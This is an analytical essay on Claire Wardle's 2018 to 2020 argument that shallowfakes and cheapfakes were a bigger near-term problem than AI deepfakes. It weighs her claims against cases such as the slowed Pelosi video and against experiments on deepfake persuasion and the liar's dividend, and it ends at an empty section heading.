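# Claire Wardle on deepfakes and shallowfakes, 2018 to 2020

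## Wardle, First Draft and the kinds of manipulated media

Claire Wardle studies how false and misleading material spreads online. Between 2018 and 2020, newspapers and politicians were growing alarmed about deepfakes, which are video, audio or images made or altered with machine learning so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. Wardle argued publicly in those years that cruder fakes were the larger problem in the near term. These are usually called "shallowfakes" or "cheapfakes", and they are misleading media made without AI, for instance by slowing or cutting a recording or by putting an untrue caption on a genuine one.

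Wardle came to the subject from newsroom verification, the work of checking whether a picture or clip from social media shows what its poster claims. She has a doctorate in communication from the University of Pennsylvania, and in 2009 she led a BBC Academy project to train BBC News staff in verification. By 2014 she was working for the UN refugee agency. In First Draft's *Understanding Information Disorder*, a guide she wrote in 2019 and updated in 2020, she recalls that she and her colleagues at the agency fought Facebook pages on which smugglers used its logo to sell places on boats across the Mediterranean. She has also been research director at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism.

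First Draft, the non-profit Wardle led, began in 2015 as a coalition of nine organisations and closed in June 2022. It trained journalists and ran joint projects such as CrossCheck, in which newsrooms checked one another's work during the 2017 French election. Wardle told Wang of Nieman Lab that CrossCheck was a ten-week trial "based on some hunches", and that First Draft tested those hunches afterwards.

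### Information disorder

By early 2017 Wardle had given up on the phrase "fake news". Much of the material that worried her was genuine content in a misleading frame, and much of it was memes and rumour, which nobody would call news. Politicians had also taken up the phrase as a weapon against reporters. In an article that February, Wardle (2017) offered a list of seven types of content instead. Later that year the Council of Europe, which had commissioned a longer study from her and the writer Hossein Derakhshan, published the result. Wardle and Derakhshan (2017), in *Information disorder*, used the title phrase as an umbrella for three things, which they told apart by asking whether the content is false and whether the person spreading it means harm:

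- Misinformation is false, but the person sharing it means no harm and often believes it.
- Disinformation is false, and someone makes or shares it in order to cause harm.
- Malinformation is genuine, and someone shares it in order to cause harm. Wardle's example is the leak of emails that Russian agents took from the Democratic National Committee and Hillary Clinton's campaign.

An item can change class as it travels. A lie that starts as disinformation becomes misinformation once a believer passes it on to friends.

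The seven types describe the content itself. Wardle arranged them from low to high harm: satire or parody, false connection (a headline or caption the content does not support), misleading content, false context, imposter content (which misuses a trusted name or logo), manipulated content and fabricated content. Three matter most for the argument about deepfakes.

False context is genuine content that someone shares with untrue information about what it shows. After the 2017 attack on Westminster Bridge in London, a Russian-run account posted a real photograph of a Muslim woman walking past a victim and presented her as indifferent. She was in fact traumatised and on the phone to a relative or friend. Manipulated content is genuine content that someone has partly altered. For example, a hoaxer changed a video of the school-shooting survivor Emma González tearing up a gun target so that she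 seemed to tear up the US Constitution. Fabricated content is entirely false, like the 2016 story that Pope Francis had endorsed Donald Trump. Wardle put deepfakes in this last category, as the next wave of fabrication.

The scheme is imprecise in places. Wardle lists false context as a type of mis- and disinformation, yet in the same guide she describes reframed genuine material as malinformation. Both labels are defensible, since the picture is genuine and the claim about it is false. She also puts fabricated content at the high-harm end of her scale, but writes that anything with "a kernel of truth" persuades people far better. The scale should probably be read as a teaching aid, not as a ranking of what does most damage in practice.

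### What a deepfake was in 2018, and how the press covered it

A Reddit user coined "deepfake" in 2017 for fake celebrity pornography. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Digital Deep Fakes* describes the technique as pasting one person's face like a mask over someone else's in an existing video. The early face-swap programs mostly used a pair of neural networks called autoencoders. The two networks shared an encoder, which learned to compress pictures of both faces into a short description of pose and expression. Each network had its own decoder, which learned to rebuild one person's face from that description. The programs produced the swap by feeding one person's expressions into the other person's decoder, frame by frame.

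The meaning of "deepfake" was still unsettled in July 2018. WITNESS (2018), an organisation that helps people use video to document human rights abuses, wrote that the word dominated the conversation but strictly meant only face-swaps. It preferred "synthetic media" for the wider group of techniques, which already included voice cloning, software that controls a real person's face like a puppet, and tools for removing objects from a scene.

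By then, newspapers had shifted their focus from pornography to the possible end of democracy. In *Conjecturing fearful futures*, Wahl-Jorgensen and Carlson (2021) studied English-language coverage from 1 January 2018 to 1 July 2019. They searched a news database for stories of at least 500 words that used the term three times or more. After removing duplicates and irrelevant items, they had 387 stories, 58 percent of them from US outlets. Most of the coverage was about things that had not happened. The London *Times* asked readers to imagine a fake recording of Trump authorising a nuclear strike on North Korea. The *Daily Star* ran a headline that put the "point of no return for world" two years away. Lacking real cases, reporters supplied detailed imaginary ones, a habit Wahl-Jorgensen and Carlson call "conjectured specificity".

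Some newsrooms made the missing examples themselves. BuzzFeed worked with the director Jordan Peele on a fake video of Barack Obama insulting Trump, the Australian broadcaster ABC faked Australia's prime minister, and the *Mail on Sunday* faked the actress Emma Thompson promoting Brexit, which she opposed. Wahl-Jorgensen and Carlson think the fear also benefited journalists, because professional journalism was so often the proposed remedy. Their sample includes Wardle, who told Global News of Canada in June 2019 that societies need gatekeepers.

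The study is limited evidence that the alarm was excessive. Wahl-Jorgensen and Carlson report no count of alarmed and calm stories, so their "vast majority" rests on close reading. Their search terms would also miss a story about a miscaptioned video if the story didn't mention deepfakes. They set pornography aside to focus on politics and journalism, although it was the one use of deepfakes already hurting real people. They do establish that political deepfakes were still mostly a prediction in mid-2019.

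### The June 2018 meeting and two new words

On 11 June 2018, WITNESS and First Draft, then based at Harvard's Shorenstein Center, brought together thirty technologists, machine-learning specialists, human rights researchers and journalists to discuss how to respond to synthetic media. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants report what they heard but not who said it. WITNESS's July summary, *Mal-uses of AI-generated Synthetic Media and Deepfakes* (2018), records disagreement about how serious the threat was. Some technical researchers thought that people overstated what the tools could do and that detection would keep pace. People closer to the platforms and to vulnerable communities worried more, because faked content was already setting off communal riots and a single convincing fake of a politician could do great damage. Others feared that governments would use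 deepfakes as an excuse to restrict speech.

Several of the recommendations addressed old problems. The participants wanted platforms and search companies to build a reverse video search. Investigators could often expose a recycled photograph in thirty seconds by searching for earlier copies, but they could only search for a video by using still thumbnails. First Draft agreed to lead further research and, with WITNESS, to prepare journalists for the first serious cases.

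The words "cheapfake" and "shallowfake" both appear in that July 2018 report, side by side and in quotation marks, in a passage on the question of how synthetic media differ from older tricks. The tricks described are swapping the audio on an existing video to incite violence and presenting a video as coming from somewhere else. A few pages later, WITNESS lists a key question, which is when deepfakes will come into "as widespread usage as cheapfakes". So the idea that crude fakes were the common ones was already circulating among the people First Draft was working with. Because of the rule on attribution, the report doesn't credit either word to anyone, and there is no sign that Wardle coined them.

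Sam Gregory, the program director of WITNESS, brought the term "shallowfake" to a wider audience. In a March 2019 talk reported by MIT Technology Review, he applied it to "tens of thousands of videos" circulated with malicious intent, most of them relabelled and uploaded again. One showed a person being burned alive. People had attributed it to Ivory Coast, South Sudan, Kenya and Burma, and Gregory said it incited violence each time. The term soon came to cover edited videos as well. By July, DFRLab (2019), a research group at the Atlantic Council, was writing of "subtly edited" shallowfakes. When Gregory explained the term in DW's *In-Depth Interview* about a year later, he included deceptive cuts and slowed footage as well as false captions.

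"Cheapfake" owes its popularity largely to Britt Paris and Joan Donovan, who used it in a *Slate* article in June 2019 and made it the subject of a report that September. The report, *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes* (Paris and Donovan, 2019), sets out a spectrum of audiovisual manipulation, from machine learning to methods that need cheap software or none. Its publisher, the research institute Data & Society, credits them with coining the term. But WITNESS had printed it fourteen months before the report, and in May 2019 *About That Pelosi Video* (Chesney, Citron and Jurecic, 2019) already treated both words as current. Paris and Donovan contributed a broad definition that includes Photoshop work and even lookalike actors.

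### Three fakes and the line between shallow and deep

A video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, made the terms familiar. On 22 May 2019 a Facebook page called Politics WatchDog posted a three-minute clip of a speech she had given that day, in which she seemed to be slurring her words. According to The Washington Post's *Faked Nancy Pelosi videos, slowed to make her appear drunk* (2019), someone had slowed the footage to about 75 percent of its original speed and had apparently adjusted the pitch too. The trick depends on the pitch correction, because slowing alone lowers the voice by about five semitones, which most listeners would notice. With the pitch back near normal, the slowed speech sounds drunk.

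The clip had 1.4 million views when the *Post* first reported on it, and Nichols (2019), in *After doctored Pelosi video, expert warns of unchecked ‘misinformation campaigns’*, put the figure at 2.8 million by the end of the holiday weekend. These figures don't show how many viewers believed the clip, but some plainly did, or wanted to. Euronews (2019) found guests on *Fox & Friends* pushing the idea that Pelosi slurred her words after journalists had debunked the videos. News coverage also added to the clip's reach. Chesney and colleagues relay a remark by Twitter's co-founder Biz Stone that only 300 people on Twitter had watched the clip before the media began reporting on it.

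Ferran, Gallagher and Parkinson (2019), in *Manipulated Nancy Pelosi video may be a sign of things to come*, reported that YouTube removed the manipulated Pelosi video, while Facebook left it up but showed it to fewer people after fact-checkers rated it false. Twitter declined to comment, and at least one copy stayed online there. President Trump tweeted a different clip, a Fox Business montage of Pelosi's verbal stumbles that had not been slowed.

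The slowed video is easy to classify. Wardle categorizes it as manipulated content, it involved no AI, and anyone could compare it with the original on C-SPAN, as Associated Press (2019) journalists did.

A photograph that circulated before the 2018 US midterm elections needed even less work. A Facebook post presented it as a picture of the "caravan" of migrants then travelling north through Central America, but it showed Syrian refugees on the Greek island of Lesbos in 2015. The only deception was the false context. Nobody altered the image, so forensic software has nothing to find. Paris and Donovan make the same point about a video that manipulators in India passed off as evidence of child kidnapping, which led to violence. They write that there are "no pixels out of order". The only way to expose such a fake is to find where the material came from.

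A voice recording from Brazil is the hardest of the three cases to classify. During the 2018 presidential campaign, an attacker stabbed the candidate Jair Bolsonaro, who spent the next 17 days in hospital. An audio message then circulated in which Bolsonaro appeared to curse at the nurses and say that "the theater is over", as if the stabbing had been staged to win sympathy. Forensic audio specialists concluded that the voice belonged to a very good human impersonator. Wardle lists the recording as imposter content.

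The impersonation is a shallowfake by technique, at least if one follows Paris and Donovan in counting lookalikes and, presumably, soundalikes. But it involved no edit and no false caption on a real recording. Someone invented speech and attributed it to a real person, which is what people feared from deepfakes, and a cloned voice reading the same lines would have had the same effect on a listener. Peele's Obama video, the best-known deepfake of 2018, also falls between the two categories. Software produced the moving face, but Peele performed the words himself, as an impression of Obama.

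Wardle's own categories depend on how much of the content is genuine, not on the tool used to make it. A face-swap leaves most of the original footage in place, so by her definition it could just as well be manipulated content as fabricated content. When artists released a deepfake of Mark Zuckerberg in 2019, CBS objected to it as imposter content because it carried the network's logo. WITNESS had predicted that synthetic media would appear as satire and as imposter, recycled, manipulated and fabricated content.

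The boundary between shallow and deep is therefore one of technique, which affects what a fake costs, who can make it and how to expose it. The harm a fake does need not depend on technique. Gregory told DW that the impact of the two can be exactly the same, and that someone who receives a WhatsApp message cares whether it is true, not how it was made. He still thought the distinction worth keeping, because deepfakes can show a person's face saying or doing things that ordinary editing cannot. But the distinction can be hard to apply, because counting each kind requires finding out how each fake was made, and for the Bolsonaro recording that took forensic specialists.

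## What Wardle said about deepfakes

### Two statements in December 2018

Wardle dismissed deepfakes most bluntly in December 2018, in the journalism website Nieman Lab's annual series of predictions for the coming year. Her headline began "Forget deepfakes". She complained of a year of "hyperbolic headlines" about them and wrote that they were not what she was worried about "at all". Two other contributors to the series chose deepfakes and AI-generated fakes as their subject for 2019.

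She gave two reasons for the dismissal. She wrote that academics and technologists agreed the technology was "roughly four years away" from the sophistication that could do real harm, which points to late 2022, and that others were racing to build tools to detect it. Wardle named no academics and no study, and she did not define "real harm". She probably also overstated the agreement, since the experts at the June 2018 meeting had been divided. However, the WITNESS summary of that meeting lists technical limits that make a delay of some years plausible. The programs needed many good pictures of the target and a lot of computing power, left visible flaws, and often failed to produce a convincing fake.

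Wardle herself worried about partisan memes. First Draft had spent six months monitoring the Brazilian presidential election and the US midterms, and most of what it found had some truth in it, such as recycled pictures and easily misread statistics. People mostly shared this material as single images rather than articles. It mostly concerned election integrity, immigration, hatred of particular groups and conspiracy theories about global networks of power. Wardle feared its slow, cumulative effect, especially in WhatsApp groups, Instagram Stories and other closed or short-lived spaces, where messages come from friends and family. She formally predicted that misinformation would move into those spaces in 2019 and become harder to track.

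In this text Wardle was comparing deepfakes with something wider than shallowfakes. A meme can mislead without being fake, and she gave an example the same month in a talk to journalists in London, at a Google event that Cooke (2018), in *GNI Innovation Forum*, dates to 7 December. Wardle opened with a post from before the midterms that compared illegal immigrants' share of certain federal crimes with their much smaller share of the population. She told the audience the figures were accurate. The word "federal" made the post misleading, because most crimes in the United States fall under state law, while federal cases include such things as trafficking drugs across the border.

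In the London talk she said more mildly that deepfakes "are not the worry yet". She also hedged her prediction, writing "Maybe I'm being naive" just before dismissing deepfakes. She allowed that she might be too much of a technological determinist about memes, and that they might turn out to have no outsized effect. She worried anyway because the long-term studies would take ten years, and she didn't think society had that long. This is reasonable, but the same reasoning equally justifies preparing for deepfakes before the evidence comes in, which First Draft had agreed to do with WITNESS.

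### The texts of 2019

Wardle continued to appear as an expert on deepfakes. In 2019 she made a video explainer about them for The New York Times's opinion section. At that year's Online News Association conference, she moderated *Preparing for the Future of Deepfakes*, a session aimed partly at newsrooms that wanted a protocol for handling them. She wrote very little about deepfakes in her longer pieces.

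Scientific American published the first of these, Wardle's *Misinformation Has Created a New World Disorder*, for general readers in late August 2019. At least the opening paragraphs are unchanged, but the current online version includes later material. Wardle mentions elections she monitored up to 2020 and six years of debate since the events of 2016, which suggests the article was revised in about 2022.

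The word "deepfake" appears nowhere in this online text. Wardle gives a whole section to memes, and her main example of a doctored recording is the slowed Pelosi video. She uses it to argue that manipulators now weaponise context more than content. The example doesn't quite fit, because whoever slowed the clip altered its content. The absence of the word "deepfake" doesn't prove much about her view in 2019, since the revision may have added or removed passages. It shows only that she could make her full case about misinformation without deepfakes.

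Wardle's October 2019 guide for journalists mentions deepfakes at the very end, where she looks ahead to a "next wave" of fabricated content powered by AI and gives the Obama and Zuckerberg videos as previews. First Draft later updated the guide online, and the current version includes a count of satirical websites from September 2020. The passage on deepfakes probably dates from the original version, though, because it presents the 2019 Zuckerberg clip as the most recent case.

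Wardle also describes fabricated videos that needed no machine learning. In 2012 students used computer graphics to show an eagle snatching a baby in a park, and the clip drew more than 40 million views before the truth came out. In 2014 filmmakers in Malta staged a boy's rescue of a girl under fire in Syria, and the New York Post put stills from the video on its front cover. Wardle published the guide's introduction as a separate article on 23 October 2019, under a headline about how the techniques of 2016 had evolved. She meant that they had shifted towards reframing genuine material.

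### The record from 2020

Wardle's chapter in the *Verification Handbook*, a manual for reporters, is mostly definitions. *The Age of Information Disorder*, as the chapter is called, gives deepfakes one sentence, which covers audio as well as video, and offers no forecast. Wardle writes that false context is the category "where we see the most content". *It matters how platforms label manipulated media*, a post she wrote with Saltz, Shane and two others, similarly calls old images in a new context a "far more common problem" than deepfakes.

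Wardle spoke more fully about deepfakes at the International Symposium on Online Journalism (ISOJ), where she chaired a panel on 24 July 2020 (date from ISOJ's *Basic principles of journalism are key to identifying authenticity of visual content*). She told the audience that she was not losing sleep over deepfakes "right now", according to ISOJ's transcript, *How to fight deepfake and cheapfake videos* (2020). She was more worried that people would dismiss real footage by calling it a deepfake, an advantage that scholars call the "liar's dividend". But she added that the threat was real, and that "we could actually be in really serious trouble by 2022".

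Wardle also mentioned a case the press had reported the week before, in which a supposed University of Birmingham student had a deepfake as a profile picture. She thought head-on portraits like this were clearly a problem already, and that the open question was how long more sophisticated deepfakes would take to appear.

Wardle showed more concern about two other subjects, the harm deepfakes do to women and audio impersonation. After a Reuters producer reminded the panel that most deepfakes were pornographic, Wardle said that people who are flippant about deepfakes forget that they are "a huge problem for women". She then said that if anything kept her up at night it was audio impersonation, and cited the fake Bolsonaro recording. That recording involved no AI, so her concern about audio extended beyond deepfakes. WhatsApp voice messages reach reporters without useful metadata, and no search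 engine can look for earlier copies of a sound. She expected many more such messages in the United States.

The ISOJ transcript also shows that Wardle used the word "shallowfake" at least once, though she distanced herself from the term, speaking of a very serious problem with "so-called shallowfakes". She used "cheapfakes" more freely in the same session. Neither word appears in the Nieman Lab prediction, the Handbook chapter, or the current online texts of the Scientific American article and the guide. In those four pieces she wrote of false context, manipulated content and misleading material. "Shallowfake" is thus a fair label for part of what she meant, but it was not her usual word.

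### Whether she changed her mind

Wardle's 2020 comments on deepfakes look like a reversal of her 2018 dismissal. In *When You Can't Trust Your Eyes*, published in the teen magazine Scholastic Upfront, she calls deepfakes "eerily dystopian" and says they will only get more realistic and cheaper to make.

The difference is mostly one of time frame. In December 2018 she said serious harm was about four years away, and in July 2020 she still gave the date as 2022. If she had changed her mind about the technology, she would probably have changed that date. The "dystopian" line is also largely a forecast. Elsewhere in the same article, she says fake videos work mainly because of existing anger and fear, not technical sophistication. The article also uses the word "shallowfakes", but it is the magazine's word and doesn't appear in any quotation from her.

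Wardle's forecast for politics and news did not change, but her account of the present did. In 2018 she predicted real harm in the future and left out pornography. By July 2020 she was describing a large harm that deepfakes were already causing. That is hard to reconcile with not being worried "at all", and the later position is the better one.

When someone at the ISOJ panel asked for statistics on whether fakes spike around elections, Wardle answered that the data were "really, really poor" because such content is so hard to define. She added that a count that included pornography would consist mostly of pornography. Her claim that crude fakes were the larger near-term problem was therefore about news and politics, and she based it on the experience of people who check such material for a living.

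### What Wardle recommended

Wardle thought the danger lay in people's readiness to share, so much of her advice is about habits. In the Scientific American article, she criticises media literacy teaching for assuming that the public simply needs to be smarter. She would rather train "emotional skepticism", the ability to resist posts designed to provoke fear or prejudice. She also suggests that everyone try to buy a Facebook advertisement once, to see how narrowly an advertiser can choose an audience. In Scholastic Upfront, she gives a stricter rule that people should not share anything unless they know it is completely true. Taken literally, this would also stop most sharing of true news, because few readers can check it.

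The central idea for journalists is the "tipping point". If a newsroom reports a rumour too early, it gives the rumour an audience it would not otherwise have had, and if it waits too long, people already believe it. In the Handbook chapter Wardle concedes that the point is hard to find and differs by place, topic and platform, so the idea helps an editor decide what to weigh but not when to publish. Some of her other advice is easier to follow. In London she told reporters not to repeat a lie in a headline, since hardly anyone reads the 800-word fact-check underneath. She also wanted newsrooms to train their staff, and to decide in advance whether reporters may enter anonymous forums and report on what they find there.

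By 2020 she was also urging "pre-bunking", or warning people about a trick before they meet it. She told the ISOJ audience about a newsroom that had investigated a common type of election-day video, in which a voting machine seems to select the wrong name. The cause was dried-out glue behind the screens of old machines. The newsroom planned to hold the explanation until election night, in case such a video appeared, but Wardle told them to publish it at once. First Draft had just started a 14-day text-message course on manipulators' tactics and was about to test it in a randomised trial.

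Her position on the platforms is less settled. In the Nieman Lab prediction, she wrote that there was little they could or should do about legal partisan content. In the current text of the Scientific American article, she wants people to remain free to post what they like but doesn't want algorithms to promote material designed to mislead or to incite hatred. Such material would not, for example, trend on Twitter or appear among YouTube's recommendations. These views are compatible, because a platform can decline to promote a post without removing it.

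The proposal still requires somebody to decide what is misleading. In the First Draft guide, Wardle recalls that an engineer at a large technology company once asked her to define "misleading", and that she repeatedly struggled to answer. She gave this as a reason why AI was a long way from being able to flag such content, but it is also a problem for her own proposal. Reducing amplification would also do little in WhatsApp groups, where people forward messages themselves, and such closed groups had worried her most in 2018.

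Finally, she asked for calm, writing in Scientific American that fearmongering would feed conspiracy theories and lower trust in good sources, and comparing the slow building of resilience to the way people got used to wearing sunscreen. Yet she admitted that the alarm had been useful to her. She told the ISOJ audience that she and others had worked on manipulated images for about a decade, but nobody took the subject seriously until the "sexy name" of deepfakes came along. Now people invited her to talk about deepfakes, and she would "sneak in" and tell them to worry about cheapfakes. Two months later she spoke on another such panel, ONA's *Election 2020* (2020), which had deepfakes in its full title.

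## The reasons for putting shallowfakes first, and the objections

Wardle never set out her case as a formal argument. Across her articles, guide and talks, though, she relied on four claims:

- **Prevalence:** most of the misleading material around elections is genuine material that someone has recycled or reframed.
- **Persuasion:** people believe and share a falsehood more readily when it contains some truth.
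- **Evasion:** reframed genuine material gets past the filters and fact-checking rules that catch outright fakes.
- **Cost of alarm:** frightening people about fakes makes them distrust real footage and good sources.

Shallowfakes' prevalence, persuasiveness and ability to evade detection are reasons to expect them to do more damage than deepfakes. Alarm about deepfakes can also do harm, which is a reason not to exaggerate the threat even if they are dangerous.

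### Prevalence

Wardle's evidence was First Draft's monitoring of the 2018 elections in Brazil and the United States. In her Nieman Lab prediction she described "most of what we saw", which was the impression of experienced people, but gave no number of items, sampling method or rule for what counted. In Scientific American she extended the observation to eight elections between 2016 and 2020, again without figures.

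Monitoring of this kind can mislead. Wardle herself pointed out that researchers can study only what platforms let them see, and that their tools handle text much better than images. A recycled photograph is also easy to recognise once someone finds an earlier copy, while a convincing deepfake might pass as real and never be counted. Few deepfakes are likely to have been missed this way in 2018, when the programs that made them still left visible flaws.

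Other people's findings support Wardle's view. According to MIT Technology Review's *The biggest threat of deepfakes isn’t the deepfakes themselves* (2019), the detection company Deeptrace knew of no disinformation campaign that had used a deepfake. Darren Linvill, who studies Russian trolls at Clemson University, said in Axios' *Why the deepfakes threat is shallow* that Russia's Internet Research Agency had barely used true "fake news" after early 2015. Wardle was probably right that shallowfakes were more common than deepfakes in political deception in those years.

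Deeptrace also produced the best count of deepfakes from the period. In *The State of Deepfakes*, Ajder, Patrini and colleagues (2019) found 14,678 deepfake videos online in June and July 2019, up from 7,964 the previous December. Sites devoted to deepfake pornography held 13,254 of them, and mainstream pornography sites held another 802. The remaining 622, about 4 percent, were of other kinds. On the 14 YouTube channels the team examined, politicians made up 12 percent of the people shown. On the five largest deepfake pornography sites, every subject was a woman, and four of those sites had drawn more than 134 million views. Ajder told IEEE Spectrum that the team had not found one pornographic deepfake of a man (*World's First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web*).

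The team searched only the English-speaking internet, and mostly looked for sites, channels and videos openly labelled as deepfakes. They would probably have missed a deepfake whose maker passed it off as real, so the count can't show how rare deceptive political deepfakes were. It probably also understates the harm to private women, because the team identified victims by looking up names in Wikidata, a public database that omits most private people. They also counted only videos, which leaves out the output of DeepNude, an app that turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude in 30 seconds. Its makers reported 95,464 active users in June 2019, the month they launched it.

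Tech Times (2019) reported Ajder's complaint that the debate was all about politics and fraud while deepfake pornography was already harming many women. The complaint also applies to Wardle's 2018 dismissal. She was discussing politics and news, but pornography overlaps with both. In April 2018, eight months before she wrote, a pornographic deepfake of the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub went viral. Knowable Magazine attributes the attack to Ayyub's investigations, which had offended India's ruling party. Humiliating a reporter for her work is a political use of a deepfake.

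A more general objection is that a count of fakes does not measure harm. Even if shallowfakes outnumber deepfakes by a thousand to one, deepfakes do more total harm if the average deepfake does more than a thousand times as much harm as the average shallowfake. This matters less when one of the numbers is close to zero, as it was for deepfakes in the 2018 campaigns, but it matters a great deal for a forecast, because a low count in 2018 is weak evidence about 2022. Wardle later had doubts about sorting content item by item. In *Misunderstanding Misinformation* (2023), she called the division into misinformation, disinformation and malinformation "overly simple" and wrote that researchers who label individual posts miss the larger pattern.

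### Persuasion

Wardle writes in the guide that a kernel of truth makes a falsehood far more persuasive, but she cites no study. Her explanation in Scientific American is that people use mental shortcuts to judge what is credible, and familiar material feels true. She adds that a meme leaves part of its argument unstated, so the viewer supplies the missing step and feels connected to others who get the point. Her explanation is plausible, but familiarity should also make a deepfake of a well-known politician more believable.

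The political communication researchers Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick tested whether a political deepfake deceives people, and summarised the experiment for Good Authority. They randomly assigned 2,005 British adults to watch one of three cuts of Peele's fake Obama video. One was four seconds long and contained only the insult to Trump, another ran for 26 seconds and ended with it, and the third was the full video, in which a split screen reveals Peele as the speaker. Participants then said whether Obama had ever called Trump that name. Vaccari and Chadwick treated "yes" as a sign of deception and "don't know" as a sign of uncertainty.

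| Version watched | Answered "yes" | Answered "don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 14.9% | 35.1% |
| 26 seconds | 16.4% | 36.9% |
| Full video with the reveal | 16.9% | 27.5% |

The deceptive cuts fooled no more people than the full video did, but they raised the share who were unsure by 8.5 percentage points. People who were unsure trusted news on social media less afterwards, by about 0.175 points on a four-point scale, so the average loss of trust through uncertainty was about 0.015 points (0.175 × 0.085). That is a very small effect, though it comes from one viewing of one clip.

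The experiment is weaker support for Wardle than it first appears, mainly because nobody in it watched a shallowfake, so the results cannot rank deepfakes against shallowfakes. The insult was also out of character for Obama, and a subtler line might have fooled more people. The 26-second cut opens with the fake Obama warning that enemies can make anyone seem to say anything. Some participants may also have answered "yes" or "don't know" because they were thinking of what Obama might say in private.

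An experiment by Barari, Lucas and Munger (2021) comes closer. *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) reports that it showed deepfakes persuade people, but about as much as false text does. This supports Wardle's view that the technology had no special power over viewers. It doesn't show that a partly true falsehood is more effective than an invented one, which remained the least tested of her claims.

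### Evasion

Wardle writes in the First Draft guide that as platforms became tougher on fake accounts and invented stories, manipulators learned that automated systems were less likely to catch genuine material that had been reframed, some of which was not eligible for fact-checking. To flag such a post, software would have to find the original quotation, statistic or picture, identify which fragment the post uses, and decide whether the cut significantly changes the meaning. That last step depends on context, which software of the time handled badly.

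Satire was another way around the rules. Before the 2017 French election, the satirical site Le Gorafi joked that Emmanuel Macron felt dirty after touching poor people's hands. Partisan Facebook pages repeated the joke as fact and added real footage of Macron wiping his hands during a factory visit.

Britt Paris told MIT Technology Review that deepfake detection methods could not have caught the slowed Pelosi video or a video of the CNN reporter Jim Acosta that the White House press secretary shared in November 2018. Someone had sped up the Acosta footage, which made him look aggressive towards an intern who was reaching for his microphone. The White House used the incident to justify taking away his press pass, which it returned about two weeks later.

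In her comparison, Wardle also assumed that tools for detecting deepfakes would keep improving, a point on which experts disagreed. In August 2019 an engineer at the security firm ZeroFOX, which was about to sell a detection service, told Axios that people would still be able to trust audio and video. But Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at Berkeley, estimated that technology able to tell real from fake conclusively was decades away (quoted in Chesney and Citron, *Deep Fakes*, 2019).

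A 2019 report from the Brookings Institution explains why detection might fail altogether. Many synthetic images came from a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator makes fakes, the discriminator tries to tell them from real images, and the generator adjusts its output until it can usually fool the discriminator. A deepfake detector does the same job as a discriminator, so a forger who obtains the detector can train a generator to beat it. Even a published description of a flaw helps forgers. After researchers reported in 2018 that faces in deepfakes blinked unnaturally, fakes that blinked properly appeared within a few months. The report predicted that within a decade software would be unable to detect the best deepfakes.

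However, the forger needs access to the detector, and the report recommended that researchers stop releasing theirs openly. A fake tuned to beat one detector might also fail against another. Still, if the argument holds, shallowfakes may have only a temporary advantage in evading detectors. If detectors stop working, investigators have to expose both shallowfakes and deepfakes by finding the source. The reverse video search that First Draft and WITNESS wanted in 2018 would help with both, since most deepfakes of the time reused public footage.

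Getting past the filters may also matter less than Wardle supposed. In *Deepfake videos pose a threat, but ‘dumbfakes’ may be worse* (Dupuy and Ortutay, 2019), Farid observed that people were willing to believe the slowed Pelosi video even though anyone could easily find the original footage.

### The cost of alarm

Wardle's larger worry by 2020 was what Chesney and Citron had named the liar's dividend, the benefit a liar gets from calling a genuine recording a deepfake. The claim works better on an audience that knows convincing fakes exist, so the benefit grows as public education about deepfakes succeeds. It also takes almost no effort, because the liar doesn't have to make anything.

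The standard example comes from Gabon. By late 2018 President Ali Bongo had been out of public view for months, and the government said he had suffered a stroke. To end the speculation, it released a video of his New Year's address. Bongo looked odd in it, and many people, including the politician Bruno Moubamba, called it a deepfake. A week later soldiers attempted a coup, citing the video. Forensic analysts found no sign of manipulation, and Bongo later appeared in public.

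MIT Technology Review probably overstated the case when it concluded that the mere idea of deepfakes had sped up Gabon's unravelling. According to Ajder and colleagues, the soldiers cited Bongo's odd appearance as proof that something was wrong with him. A genuine video of a man recovering from a stroke would support that complaint just as well. Gabon is also an awkward example of the liar's dividend, because the people who called the video a deepfake were not hiding anything and the video seems to have been real.

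A Malaysian case is closer to the definition of the dividend. In June 2019 a sex video appeared that allegedly showed a cabinet minister with another man, in a country where sex between men is illegal. The minister and his supporters, including the prime minister, called it a deepfake, while the other man said it was real. International experts found no sign of manipulation, but that does not prove a video genuine, so it is unclear whether anyone benefited from calling a real video fake. Patrini (2019), in *Mapping the deepfake landscape*, presented the Gabon and Malaysia cases as perhaps the most powerful signs that deepfakes were already destabilising politics, although nobody had shown that either video was a deepfake.

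Better evidence comes from two online experiments that Ternovski and colleagues ran with Americans in 2020. In one, 1,396 people watched an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw the real recording and half saw a face-swapped version. Half of each group also saw a warning above the video that computers could now make people appear to say things they never said. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they agreed that the video was a deepfake. The warning raised suspicion of the deepfake by 0.5 points and of the real recording by 0.73 points, so it did not help people tell them apart.

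The other experiment used a genuine clip from 2002 in which Mitt Romney promised to protect abortion rights, an unusual position for a Republican. All 1,925 participants knew Romney's party. Among those who saw no warning, 24.2 percent agreed that the clip was a deepfake, compared with 34.6 percent of those who saw the warning. The warning also reduced the share who said that Romney had ever supported access to abortion by 14.1 percentage points.

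In daily life a warning rarely appears directly above the video a person is judging, and the experiments do not show how long the suspicion lasts. Ternovski and colleagues also caution against extending the result to every kind of information about deepfakes. It is therefore unclear whether explainers, including the one Wardle made for The New York Times, carry the same risk. An explainer that mostly tells viewers that anyone can fake anything is close to the tested warning and probably has a similar effect. One that teaches a practical way to check a video might do better. Ternovski and colleagues cite experiments in which some kinds of training helped people somewhat, depending on their digital literacy, their politics and the video. Vaccari and Chadwick found that the full Peele video left viewers less uncertain than the deceptive cuts did, but it did so by revealing that it was fake,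 and they did not test whether those viewers judged other videos any better.

Warnings about shallowfakes may do as much harm as warnings about deepfakes. Ternovski and colleagues point to earlier studies in which general warnings about fake news made people doubt true headlines. Someone who has learned to suspect the caption on every real photograph is also easier for a liar to deceive. This harm is a reason to word any warning carefully, but it doesn't support ranking shallowfakes above deepfakes.

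### The case for deepfakes as the graver danger

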